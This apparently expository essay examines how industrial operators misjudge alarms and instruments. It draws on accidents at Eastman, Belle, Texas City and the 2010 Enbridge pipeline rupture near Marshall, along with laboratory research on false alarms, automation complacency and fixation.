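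In two of the French accidents, the operators suspected the wrong instrument. In January 2007, staff at a metallurgical plant ignored repeated pressure alarms on a tank of zirconium tetrachloride, a chemical that gives off acid fumes in moist air. They trusted a weighing device that showed 132 tonnes in a tank with room for 150, although nobody had checked the device's accuracy for six years. A vent pipe burst, the transfer continued for another hour, and the fumes made three employees of a neighbouring company unwell. At a refinery in January 2009, a high-level alarm sounded on a petrol tank while the level gauge showed 10 metres, well below the limit of 14.6. The gauge had an error of 4 metres. The procedure required staff to stop the pumps, but filling went on for more than two hours and about 10 cubic metres of fuel overflowed.

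When two instruments disagree, one of them is wrong, and the faulty sensor could be either one. The operators in both accidents believed the reading that allowed them to carry on.

### Two warnings that were probably right

On 4 October 1960, an explosion at Eastman's aniline plant in the United States killed 16 people and injured more than 300. Hours earlier, staff had trouble starting up a distillation column and put it on total reflux, returning all the condensed vapour to the column. A thermocouple near the bottom read 121 °C where the staff expected 102 °C. They concluded that it had failed and asked a technician to replace it, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' safety note *What if that “wrong” instrument reading is correct?* (2019).

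The thermocouple was probably working. Many years later, engineers modelled the column, assuming that the start-up had damaged its trays, the plates where separation takes place. The model predicted a build-up of nitrobenzene, which is unstable at high concentrations in such a mixture. That build-up would explain a reading of 121 °C. Mason (2019), in *Looking Back to See Forward*, a presentation for Eastman, marks 121 °C on a diagram of the mixture's boiling behaviour as the temperature of an azeotrope, a blend that boils without changing composition. A reading that matches a physical property of the mixture is less likely to be a random fault.

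The conclusion is only probable because it rests on the assumed damage to the trays, and Eastman's own 1961 report listed the cause of the explosion as unknown. Even if the staff had believed the thermocouple, they would not have known that an explosion was coming. Mason notes that nobody knew which mixtures a shock would detonate until engineers gathered the data after the accident. The staff could have learned from the reading only that the column was in a state they did not understand. Lodal (2015), in *The impact of Eastman's aniline plant explosion on process safety awareness*, draws the lesson that staff should stop the operation or get expert help when readings are unexpected, which they can do without knowing what the readings mean.

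Operators at a DuPont plant in Belle, West Virginia, had a better statistical reason to dismiss a rupture disc alarm, because it had often sounded when the disc was intact. In January 2010 the disc, a thin plate that bursts to relieve pressure, broke on a reactor containing methyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas. The alarm sounded, but about 2,000 pounds of gas leaked over five days into a part of the building where people seldom went before a gas detector gave a warning. AIChE's *Don't ignore safety alarms* (2017) adds that this detector was designed for a different chemical, so the discovery was partly luck.

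In a statement, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2011) reported that operators had come to see the alarm as a nuisance they could safely ignore because of its history of false alarms. The CSB also confirmed the size and duration of the release, and reported no acute effects on anyone.

According to AIChE's note, the plant had upgraded the alarm device without the operators knowing, so their reasoning relied on false alarms from equipment that was no longer there. In the pump example, an upgrade that cut false alarms from 5% of safe shifts to 0.5% would raise the predictive value from 1.9% to 16%, but an operator who had not heard about it would still treat the alert as almost certainly false.

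### A reassuring reading that was wrong

At Texas City on 23 March 2005, operators would have been right to suspect their instruments. Workers were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated liquid hydrocarbons. A transmitter measured the liquid level, but only within a 5-foot span near the bottom, and technicians had not calibrated it for the density of the hot liquid. As the tower filled far above that span, the reading fell. It showed 97% of the span at 09:51 and 78%, or 7.9 feet, at 13:04, when the liquid had reached 158 feet. The liquid overflowed into the relief system ten minutes later, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded at 13:20.

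The CSB found that the control room operator believed the falling level reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm, with its own switch, had not sounded, and he took this as confirmation. The switch had jammed because its parts were worn and misaligned. The alarm should have sounded at about 78%, so its not sounding while the transmitter showed 97% meant that at least one of the two was wrong. But the set-point was not in the operators' procedures or training material, and nobody noticed the contradiction. The glass gauge on the tower could have shown the actual level, but it was too dirty to read.

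The alarm and the transmitter were wired independently, but the same poor maintenance had affected both. Shared errors like this undermine the arithmetic for two instruments. If there were an even chance that the pump's vibration sensor was dead, getting no alert from it after a temperature alert would lower the chance of danger from 1.9% to only 1.1%, instead of 0.2%. With L at 100 times C, the operator should still stop.

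The flow meters were a better independent check. For three hours, liquid flowed into the tower while no heavy product left it for storage. The control system showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference, so the operator would have had to compare them himself.

### A faulty sensor is a lost safeguard

Finding that a sensor is faulty does not establish that the equipment is safe. If the temperature probe on the pump is broken, its alert is no evidence of an overheated bearing, but the chance of danger only falls back to the base rate of 1 in 1,000 per shift. The operator has also lost the means of noticing the danger. With a working detector that catches 95% of cases, an undetected danger occurs in 1 shift in 20,000. Without it, the rate is twenty times higher, at 1 in 1,000. If the repair takes 30 days, the chance of at least one undetected dangerous shift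 is about 6%.

AIChE advises staff to believe their instruments until a thorough assessment shows that a reading is wrong. This overstates the probability that a reading is correct, since most alerts about rare events are false, but it is a sound rule for action because it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to carry on. AIChE suggests asking what could happen if the reading is correct, which is a question about L. The choice and order of checks depend on the equipment and the time available.

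The companies in these accidents often knew about the lost safeguards and ran the plant anyway. At Belle, the CSB found that safety alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations automatically, were not working properly before start-up. At Texas City, the day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was not enough time before start-up. The French refinery had known about the 4-metre error in its tank gauge for eight days without correcting it. This left the high-level alarm as the only reliable warning, but staff dismissed it based on the gauge they knew was wrong.

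## Do false alarms teach people to ignore true ones?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often to alerts after experiencing false ones. Researchers test for it by varying the share of alarms that are true and keeping the rest of the task the same. They have found a strong effect when people cannot check an alarm and a much weaker one when they can. The accidents at Belle and Huntington Beach are weaker evidence for the effect. Operators at both sites had heard many false or irrelevant alarms before they dismissed a true one, but accident reports leave out operators who heard just as many false alarms and still acted on the true one.

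### When people cannot check an alarm

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested how often people respond when 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms are true. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering about half the alarms when half were true. The other 10% followed an all-or-none policy, answering nearly every alarm when 75% were true and almost none when 25% were.

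Matching feels like a sensible compromise, but it produces more errors than the all-or-none policy. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. A person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. A person who answers a random 75% is right less often:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

Unequal costs can change which extreme is better, but answering some alarms at random never beats both.

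False alarms also slow people down. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded when different proportions of warnings were true. People mostly responded at once when at least 39% were true, but slowly when only 25% were, according to the summary by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

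Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system checked the quality of about six containers a minute. When a red light came on, the participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. The system flagged 80% of the faulty containers, but also 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers to create five groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the exact figures for their system.

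By the second half of the experiment, the group with 10% true alarms responded to only about 16% of its alarms, while the groups with 70% and 90% responded to almost all of theirs. Individual participants varied widely. Of the 35 for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some, usually a larger share than the share that were true, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring alarms had an immediate benefit, because the groups with fewer true alarms completed more of the arithmetic.

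### When people can check

In the second experiment, participants could look at the data behind an alarm before deciding, although this took time from the other task. The cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small in the third experiment, where Manzey and colleagues made checking take more effort. In the fourth, they added another task, and participants again ignored more alarms. Workload therefore seems to matter more than the effort of a single check.

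*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined data from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect detector while doing a second task. When the share of true alarms rose by 10 percentage points, the share of alarms people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. When fewer than roughly 70% of alarms were true, people checked more often than they obeyed without checking. The figures on checking come from only three articles, so the 70% is a rough estimate.

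Checking takes time, however, and false alarms can slow people who still answer nearly every true one. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 undergraduates to hold a drifting ball in place with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key at each failure, when the gauge left its permitted range. One group had no help and another had a perfect voice alert. A third group's alert announced all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alert never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

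Students with the false-alarm-prone system still responded to 93% of the true alerts, compared with 96% for those with the perfect system, but they took 1.7 seconds to respond instead of 0.4. They also accepted 35% of the false alerts. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students double-checked the gauge before answering. A delay of just over a second would rarely matter in a plant, but checks there can be much slower. The hand calculation at Huntington Beach took two hours, while the pump kept running.

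The false alarms also affected students when no alert was sounding. Before any alert in a trial, students whose system gave false alarms controlled the ball worse than those with the perfect system, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. This was unnecessary, since their system never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas missed failures reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is more noticeable than a miss and may damage confidence in the whole system. The experiment had only seven or eight students in each group, so it is better evidence that compliance and reliance are connected than of how strong the connection is.

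How false alarms affect a person's other work depends on whether they check the alerts or ignore them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots performed a task similar to flying while an alert warned of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with the alerts less and did the flying task better. Dixon's students kept checking the alerts and did their other task worse.

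### What happened in air traffic control

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from professionals at work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from five facilities. These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close, and 47% of them were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more cases where aircraft came too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

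This result does not clearly contradict the laboratory findings, because about 53% of the alerts were true, well above the 39% at which Getty's participants still responded quickly. The study therefore cannot show how controllers would behave if 98% of alerts were false, as in the pump example. A comparison of five facilities could also miss a modest effect.

Counting every unanswered alert as a sign of the cry-wolf effect would greatly overstate the effect, because a controller who does not respond may still have considered the alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which covers several kinds of alert, reports that controllers did not respond to most of them. Many of the alerts were very brief, and an alert that clears by itself may need no response. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell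 and Li (2024) investigated 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. They distinguish unjustified alerts from correct ones that persist because the software has not recognised that the controller has already solved the problem.

### Why the results differ

Air traffic controllers can see the aircraft on radar, so they can judge a conflict without the alert. In Manzey's first experiment, the red light was the students' only evidence about a container. An operator who has only one temperature probe to judge a bearing by is in a position more like the students' than the controllers'. At Belle, too, the daily routine was unlikely to correct a wrong dismissal.

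Another difference is that the controller's alert concerns the main task, keeping aircraft apart, while the alarm in the simulated plant competed with arithmetic that earned points. An operator starting up one unit when another raises an alarm faces a similar conflict.

Stakes may also explain part of the difference. Manzey's students gained two points for a right decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, so they lost as many points for missing a faulty container as for reworking a good one. Under that scoring, responding to alarms raises the expected score only when more than half of them are true. Students in the 10% and 30% groups who ignored nearly all alarms were therefore maximising their score. In a plant where a missed danger does far more harm than a needless stop, the same behaviour could be a serious mistake.

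Controllers also have long training and personal responsibility for the outcome, while the students had a few minutes of practice. The explanations with the firmest evidence are checking and workload, because Manzey and colleagues varied both directly. None of the experiments described so far varied the stakes or compared students with professionals.

### Does it help to know how often the system is wrong?

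If people dismiss alerts because they misjudge a detector, better information about its errors should help. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested this with 80 students in Tel Aviv. The students used the lengths of bars on a screen to decide whether a product was faulty. Half had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the rest had one that was right 70% of the time. Some students in each group learned after every decision whether they had been right.

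Wiczorek and Meyer measured how well people separated faulty products from good ones. The table shows their results converted into the share of correct decisions that someone with no bias towards either answer would make.

| | No feedback | Feedback after each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 81% | 81% |
| Student with the 90% aid | 84% | 89% |
| Student with the 70% aid | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, the good aid brought no statistically significant improvement, although students who always followed it would have been right 90% of the time. With feedback, students using the good aid came close to that level. Feedback did not help students with the poor aid, who kept following some of its advice and did worse than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel obliged to accept some of its advice and to contribute something themselves.

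Plant operators rarely receive such feedback. If an operator dismisses an alert and nothing happens, nobody may ever find out whether it was true. Operators can also keep an outdated opinion of a detector after an upgrade, as at Belle. Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which people classified underwater vessels with an aid whose reliability changed between 55% and 95%. People increased their use of the aid only slowly when it improved, and reduced their use by more when it got worse. After a plant repairs a troublesome alarm, operators may therefore take time to trust it again, unless someone shows them the new results.

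Telling people the false-alarm rate in advance has had more modest effects. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 adults from a Canadian university community to play a naval commander and find mines in sonar images. The participants were novices, not sonar operators. A detection system marked suspected mines and gave false alarms on either 12% or 24% of the images without a mine. The setting with fewer false alarms missed more mines, so both settings were right 83% of the time.

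Participants who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the system more, and their readiness to report a mine hardly changed between the settings with fewer and more false alarms. Those who did not know the rate reported mines more readily when the system gave more false alarms, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. But at least 79% of the alarms were true in both settings, so participants had little reason to ignore them. Participants were no more accurate with the system than without it in either setting. They were right on 84% of images in the second block without the system, and on 81% and 82% with it.

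In the newest study, too, people did not need the warning to do their task. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed young licensed drivers real dashcam videos in a laboratory. In the first experiment, 46 drivers knew that every video contained a hazard and had to report which side of the road it was on. Beeps half a second before the hazard cut response times by about 400 milliseconds, even though one hazard in five in that part of the experiment had no beep.

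The second experiment, with 48 other drivers, added false beeps and videos without a hazard. The warnings no longer helped, either in the group where 80% of beeps were true or in the group where 50% were. Drivers found the hazards about as quickly and accurately as they did without any warning.

Song and Wolfe see this as evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, but there are other explanations. The drivers were already watching the road and located 93% of the hazards correctly, so a warning could add little. They might also have become used to the beeps. In several earlier simulator studies, imperfect collision warnings still shortened braking times. Song and Wolfe point out that some of the conflicting studies included eight or fewer false alarms per session, while theirs included at least 20. The beeps might have helped a distracted driver more, or an operator busy with another unit.

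### When a reliable system makes people stop checking

Experience can also mislead operators when a detector is nearly always right, because they may learn to stop checking it. Researchers call this automation complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as monitoring an automated system less than one should, with errors as a result. The operator may fail to notice that an alarm is missing, or may follow a wrong one.

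In the research that Merritt and colleagues review, people were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant and they were doing something else at the same time. When monitoring was their only task, reliability made no difference. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed the automation's errors had looked less often at the part of the screen where those errors appeared. Moving the display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, which suggests that people had shifted their attention as well as their gaze. Both experts and novices were complacent.

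Some of this behaviour is reasonable. In the pump example, a team that carefully checked the bearing during every quiet shift, twice a day, would, about once in 27 years, find a danger that the detector had missed, and the checks would take time from other work. This is why researchers disagree over when to call an operator complacent. Some infer complacency from a missed failure, but a careful operator can also miss one through bad luck. Others compare how often a person checks with how often they should, which requires calculating the right rate.

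People can react strongly when they learn that an alarm system's silence is unreliable. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in another simulated chemical plant. When the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 93%, participants' unchecked reliance on silence dropped by about a quarter. The share of true alarms had to fall from 90% to 70% to reduce unchecked compliance with alarms by the same amount. But in a real plant, an operator may not learn about a missed event until it causes damage, as with the silent high-level alarm at Texas City.

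Personality may play a part. Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online and asked how often they would monitor various automated systems while busy. Attitudes to monitoring accounted for about 18% of the variation in the answers. But respondents were predicting their own behaviour in imaginary situations, which is weak evidence about who would miss a failure in a control room.

False alarms and complacency need different remedies. Raising an alarm limit leads to more missed events and a quieter screen, which may encourage operators to check less. An operator can both ignore an alarm that has often been false and assume all is well when the same alarm is silent.

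### How far the results apply to plant operators

Most participants in the laboratory studies were students, and the conditions differed from those in a plant in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The table shows how common the dangerous or faulty condition was in five of the experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Condition present | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
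| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 56 students | 5% to 82% of containers | 10% to 90% |
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm group | 8 undergraduates | 50% of trials | 56% |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | 80 students | 50% of products | 70% or 90% |
| Knocton and colleagues | 70 adults at a university | 50% of images | 79% or 87% |
| Song and Wolfe, second experiment | 48 drivers aged 18 to 36 | 50% of videos | 50% or 80% |

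In the pump example, the dangerous condition occurs in 0.1% of shifts and only 1.9% of alerts are true. If response rates kept falling with predictive value, operators would ignore nearly all of those alerts. Higher stakes and better training should make them respond more often, but we cannot tell from these experiments whether that would outweigh the effect of low predictive value. Manzey's students made 100 decisions in about 13 minutes, whereas each pump operator would receive about nine temperature alerts a year. With so few cases, an operator's opinion of the alerts could depend heavily on the last one or two, or on what colleagues say.

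Wiczorek and Meyer acknowledge that real operators have far more training and experience, but expect the basic mechanisms to be similar. That seems fair for the direction of the effects, and long experience did not protect the nightshift controller at Huntington Beach. But the exact thresholds, such as 39% or 70% true alarms, depend too much on the task and payoffs to serve as design limits for a plant.

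For comparison only, hospitals and computer security centres report false-alarm rates much closer to the one in the pump example. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. It also cites studies in which hospital staff responded more slowly to true events as a result. A survey by the security company Vectra AI found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Overload alone could explain many of those unanswered alerts, and Vectra has an interest in the result because it sells security products.

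A company with several control rooms could copy the air traffic study by comparing responses to true alerts at sites with different false-alarm rates. This would take a long time for rare dangers. The pump would produce one true temperature alert about every 17 months, so even a company with 20 such pumps would collect only about 14 a year.

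## Why does a harmless explanation survive contrary evidence?

Earlier false alarms help to explain why an operator first thinks of a harmless cause, but not why a whole control room would believe in it for 17 hours, as happened after an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), three shifts of controllers mistook the rupture for a pocket of vapour in the line and twice restarted the pumps. The restarts pushed about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, equal to 81% of the estimated 843,444 gallons that escaped. By July 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million, and about 320 people had reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

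### Why a vapour pocket looks like a rupture

Enbridge ran the pipeline, Line 6B, from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. The line carried heavy crude 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Oil normally fills such a pipe from end to end, but if the pressure at some point drops too low, the oil there turns to vapour and forms a pocket that splits the liquid in two. Pipeline staff call this column separation. It is most common on high ground, where the pressure is lowest, and it also occurs during shutdowns and start-ups. Controllers can close the pocket by pumping in more oil.

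Enbridge's leak detection software looked for missing oil, like the system off Huntington Beach, and its calculations assumed a pipe full of liquid. While an empty pocket in the pipe is filling, more oil enters the line than leaves it, and the pressure beyond the pocket stays low. A rupture has the same two effects. The escaping oil also leaves an empty space in the pipe, which the software displays as column separation. An operator could therefore read the screen correctly and still be wrong about the cause.

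Continued pumping shows whether oil is filling a pocket or escaping through a hole. A pocket fills up, and then the pressure rises and oil reaches the far end, whereas oil escapes through a hole for as long as the pumps run.

### Three shifts

The day controller began a planned ten-hour shutdown at 17:55 on Sunday 25 July, Michigan time. Three minutes later the pipe, weakened by corrosion and cracks, split open about 0.6 miles past the Marshall pumping station. A shutdown by itself disturbs the pressure and stops the flow, so the staff had a harmless explanation for every alarm.

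| Time | What happened | How staff explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 17:58 | Pressure alarms sounded and the Marshall station shut itself down | The planned shutdown |
| 18:03 | The software raised its most severe leak alarm | Column separation |
| 20:00 to 20:30 | The night shift took over, with the pressure at Marshall still at zero | The night controller did not question it |
| Monday 04:04 to 05:03 | First restart: repeated leak alarms, and never more than 3 pounds per square inch leaving Marshall | Oil had drained out of the line during the shutdown |
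| 07:20 to 07:52 | Second restart: more alarms, and never more than 4 pounds per square inch | Column separation again |
| 10:16 | A shift lead asked whether to send someone to walk the line | A regional manager suspected the computer or the instruments |
| 11:17 | A gas company worker telephoned to report oil in a creek | Staff accepted that the line had ruptured |

Shortly before that call, the regional manager had agreed to a third start. Within a minute of the call, staff were closing valves on both sides of the rupture.

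People in Marshall had been smelling the oil since the previous evening. The first caller rang 911 at 21:25 on Sunday. Firefighters searched with gas detectors, which probably would not have registered the crude unless very close to it, and left at 22:54. Seven more callers reported strong smells. Dispatchers told them that the fire department had already investigated, and nobody called Enbridge.

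### What each new fact should have changed

Enbridge kept a list of "leak triggers", and the first alarms matched three of them: a sudden fall in pressure, a pumping station shutting itself down, and a leak alarm. Three triggers required an immediate shutdown and a call to field staff. The line was already stopping, but nobody made the call. Two experienced controllers said they stopped worrying about the low pressure after the leak alarm cleared. But the software's leak alarms always cleared once the flow stopped, whether or not there was a leak.

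The pressure at Marshall was harder to explain. Just before the rupture, the day controller had set a valve further down the line to hold back 200 pounds per square inch, yet the reading at Marshall stayed at zero all night.

The location was also evidence against column separation, because the ground rises no more than 100 feet between Marshall and the next station. Column separation was common across Enbridge's network, and the night leak-detection analyst blamed it for three of every five alarms he handled in a typical shift. On Line 6B, however, staff had attributed only three alarms to it in the previous year and none before that, and all three concerned a terminal much further along the line. A controller relying on the network-wide rate would expect column separation, even though Line 6B's own history gave little reason to expect it at Marshall.

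The first restart tested the explanation. A shift lead estimated that 20 minutes of pumping would close the pocket. After almost an hour, the pressure had barely moved, and Sarnia had received 71,062 gallons, about as much as operators were then pumping into the line every 11 minutes. Another Enbridge procedure required controllers to treat a shortfall of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

The staff kept believing in the pocket despite the shortfall because they used the missing oil to estimate the pocket's size. The night analyst said the column separation was severe, so the oil was filling the line instead of flowing through it. On that reasoning, a greater loss of oil only implied a bigger pocket, so no reading could count against the explanation. A pocket large enough to absorb the missing oil from both restarts would have equalled more than three miles of empty pipe, but that is only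 about 1% of the line, so the idea may not have sounded absurd in Edmonton.

Staff used circular reasoning to dismiss the alarms. In a telephone call at 06:35, the analyst told the on-call supervisor that the alarms were false because the software was unreliable during column separation. But the diagnosis of column separation came largely from the same software.

The regional manager had a better argument: if the line had ruptured in good weather, someone would have telephoned. A lack of calls is evidence against a leak if people who notice one are likely to call the company. Here they called 911, and their reports did not reach the company, much as reports of oil off Huntington Beach failed to reach that pipeline's controllers in 2021. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room had contacted people near Marshall to check.

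### Fixation and explaining away

*Behind Human Error*, which David Woods co-wrote, defines fixation as a failure to revise an assessment despite opportunities to do so. The first assessment is usually reasonable, given what people know at the time. As the situation changes, they miss the new evidence, discount it or find a way to make it fit. Someone who lacks the relevant knowledge, or never receives the evidence, is not fixated in this sense.

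De Keyser and Woods (1990), whose work the book summarises, described three patterns:

- **"Everything but that":** people try one idea after another but never consider the right one.
- **"This and nothing else":** people repeat the same action or check the same data, often noticing that it achieves nothing.
- **"Everything is O.K.":** people do not react to signs that something is wrong.

The day shift's response to the rupture resembled the third pattern, and the two restarts fit the second pattern almost exactly. The night controller noticed that pumping was not working. During the first restart he told a colleague in Sarnia that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking", but he then took part in the second restart.

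In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) studied how people first notice that something is going wrong. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents, drawn mainly from earlier interviews with nurses, firefighters, naval officers and other experienced staff. In their account, a person understands a situation through a "frame", a story that connects the known facts and influences which new facts seem important. When a fact does not fit, the person can question the frame or explain the fact away.

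Klein and colleagues speculate that people who have explained away several small discrepancies often become more committed to their frame, until something makes them drop it all at once. An older theory held instead that discrepancies add up until they pass a threshold and the person recognises a problem. If so, every odd reading in Edmonton should have brought the staff closer to suspecting a leak. Klein and colleagues propose testing whether decisive evidence has less effect on people who have already explained away minor anomalies.

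The events at Marshall fit this account, since staff held one belief for 17 hours and abandoned it within a minute. But a call from a witness who could see the oil was far better evidence than a pressure reading, and it might have changed their minds just as quickly even if they had not explained anything away. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010), a paper for anaesthetists, describes how psychologists can induce fixation in a laboratory with puzzles, but solving a puzzle is very different from running a pipeline.

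Explaining away evidence is sometimes right. Klein and colleagues describe a nurse who distrusted a quick test showing that a newborn's blood sugar was acceptable, because the baby was pale, sweating and shaking. She suspected the test strips or her own technique, so she repeated the test several times and then asked for a laboratory test. The result was 25, and anything below 45 was critical. She held on to her first idea as stubbornly as the Enbridge staff in Edmonton did, but she got an independent test that could have proved her wrong. The Enbridge staff tested their explanation only by pumping more, and when that failed, they reinterpreted the failure.

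Expertise may make fixation worse, since experts can think of more ways to explain an awkward fact. The night analyst had spent 20 years as a controller, while the controller who voiced doubts had three and a half years' experience. However, a single incident cannot establish a general rule, and experts are also better at noticing subtle signs.

### Deferring to the specialist

Enbridge had created the analyst's job in 2008 to deal with leak alarms. The analyst was supposed to judge whether the software was working properly, but one controller said the role had expanded to deciding whether to shut down the pipeline. The night analyst went further by naming a cause and proposing to restart the line with more pumping power. The NTSB concluded that he became the team's leader in practice, although he had no authority over anyone in it.

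His colleagues had little basis for challenging him. Shift leads mainly managed people, and Enbridge did not regularly test the technical knowledge of shift leads or supervisors. According to the NTSB, the supervisor who approved the second restart did not know enough to question the analyst properly. Controllers had the authority to stop the line, but they expected the analyst to declare an alarm "valid" or "false". The analysts' written instructions did not use those words. If the software showed vapour in the line, the analyst was supposed to say that the software was unreliable and that the controller must decide. After the accident, the night analyst said it was the controller's job to determine from the pressures whether there was a leak. Neither the controllers nor the analysts ruled out a rupture, and each group had reason to think the other was doing so.

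The same reversal of roles has happened elsewhere. At Detroit's airport in 1990, a captain who had just returned from a long absence let his first officer direct the aircraft on the ground in poor visibility. They taxied onto an active runway, where a departing aircraft hit theirs. In 2007, a ship's officer on his first watch left the navigation to a more experienced but unlicensed helmsman, who ran the ship onto rocks.

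Klein's *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems* (2006) argues that teams can watch more signals and draw on more kinds of expertise than an individual, but are not necessarily better at detecting problems. In Edmonton, several people seemed to have reached the same judgement independently, but most of them were relying on the analyst. Their agreement therefore added little evidence, just as repeated alerts from one faulty probe add little.

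The controller at the Sarnia terminal, who was outside the group and could follow the line on his own screen, was more sceptical. He told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both night shift leads and the analyst. The analyst dismissed the idea, and the controller, busy with other problems, did not pursue it.

### What the handovers lost

Enbridge required staff to exchange specific information at a change of shift, but only by word of mouth. The night controller said nobody told him about the alarms during the shutdown, but he did hear that the Niles pumping station was out of service because an inspection device was inside the pipe. He therefore expected a difficult start, and low pressure seemed normal to him. One of the night shift leads said he had not heard about the alarm, the shutdown or the planned restart.

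At the morning handover, the incoming shift leads heard the conclusion that the line had column separation. One controller did not accept it. He had started Line 6B without the Niles station before, and he questioned the missing volume. He checked the records and found the sharp fall in pressure at Marshall during the shutdown. This prompted the shift lead to ask about sending someone to walk the line.

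Klein and colleagues note that newcomers often diagnose a problem correctly because they have not shared the earlier assumptions. But the night shift were also newcomers, and they made the situation worse. The morning controller had looked at the original readings and had relevant experience of the line, but his discovery changed nothing because the manager decided not to send anyone. The previous day's analyst, who had first blamed column separation, was also back on duty that morning.

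### Was there pressure to restart?

None of the NTSB's 28 findings concerns commercial pressure to restart. Controllers could stop the flow without fear of punishment from the company, and the night shift stopped the pumps twice.

Controllers followed a schedule set by another department, and the vice president for customer service oversaw both scheduling and the control room. Line 6B was due to start that morning, so keeping it shut meant departing from the plan. In the 06:35 call, the supervisor offered two choices, which were to call it a leak or to call it column separation and try again. He did not suggest keeping the line shut until someone had looked at it, which would not have required deciding the cause. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the plan made restarting the default.

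The first restart also took place just after two in the morning in Edmonton. The NTSB lacked detailed information on how much the staff had slept, so it could not determine whether fatigue affected them.

### How the 10-minute rule came to be broken

Enbridge already had a rule against this mistake. In March 1991, another of its pipelines burst at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, spilling 1.7 million gallons. Controllers attributed the alarms to column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then told the regulator that controllers would shut down and isolate a line if they could not determine the cause of an abnormality within 10 minutes.

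The wording allowed a controller who had an explanation, right or wrong, to believe that the reason was established. The later procedure for suspected column separation was stricter. If the column had not recovered in 10 minutes, the controller had to stop the line and close the valves, and the shift lead had to have field staff check for a leak.

One controller told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. When the cause really was column separation, extra pumping eventually worked, so breaking the rule usually worked too. The NTSB compares this with the pattern in Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where each departure from the requirements made the next easier until departures became normal.

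A draft procedure that Enbridge had sent to staff for comment in May 2010 gave the night shift a further reason to continue. It allowed them to start a line with a known vapour pocket if they first calculated how long the pocket would take to fill. The 10 minutes would begin only after that. A colleague on the night shift had used the draft once, on a line that staff had deliberately drained into storage tanks, so everyone knew why there was a pocket. On Line 6B the shift was only guessing that there was one, and the shift lead calculated the filling time with the pumps already running.

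The first restart lasted 59 minutes and the second 32, and together they pumped 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe. If operators had stopped after the first 10 minutes and a field check had found the rupture before anyone tried again, the total would have been about 75,000 gallons, assuming an even pumping rate. Managers were confident that the 10-minute limit would keep any leak small, but their own control room regularly exceeded it.

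### Should the controllers take the blame?

The NTSB attributed the rupture and the long release to "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge, though the controllers are easy to blame because they had a rule, several alarms and a colleague warning of a leak. PHMSA also addressed its notice to the company, alleging 24 violations, 11 of them for failing to follow procedures, and proposing a penalty of almost $3.7 million.

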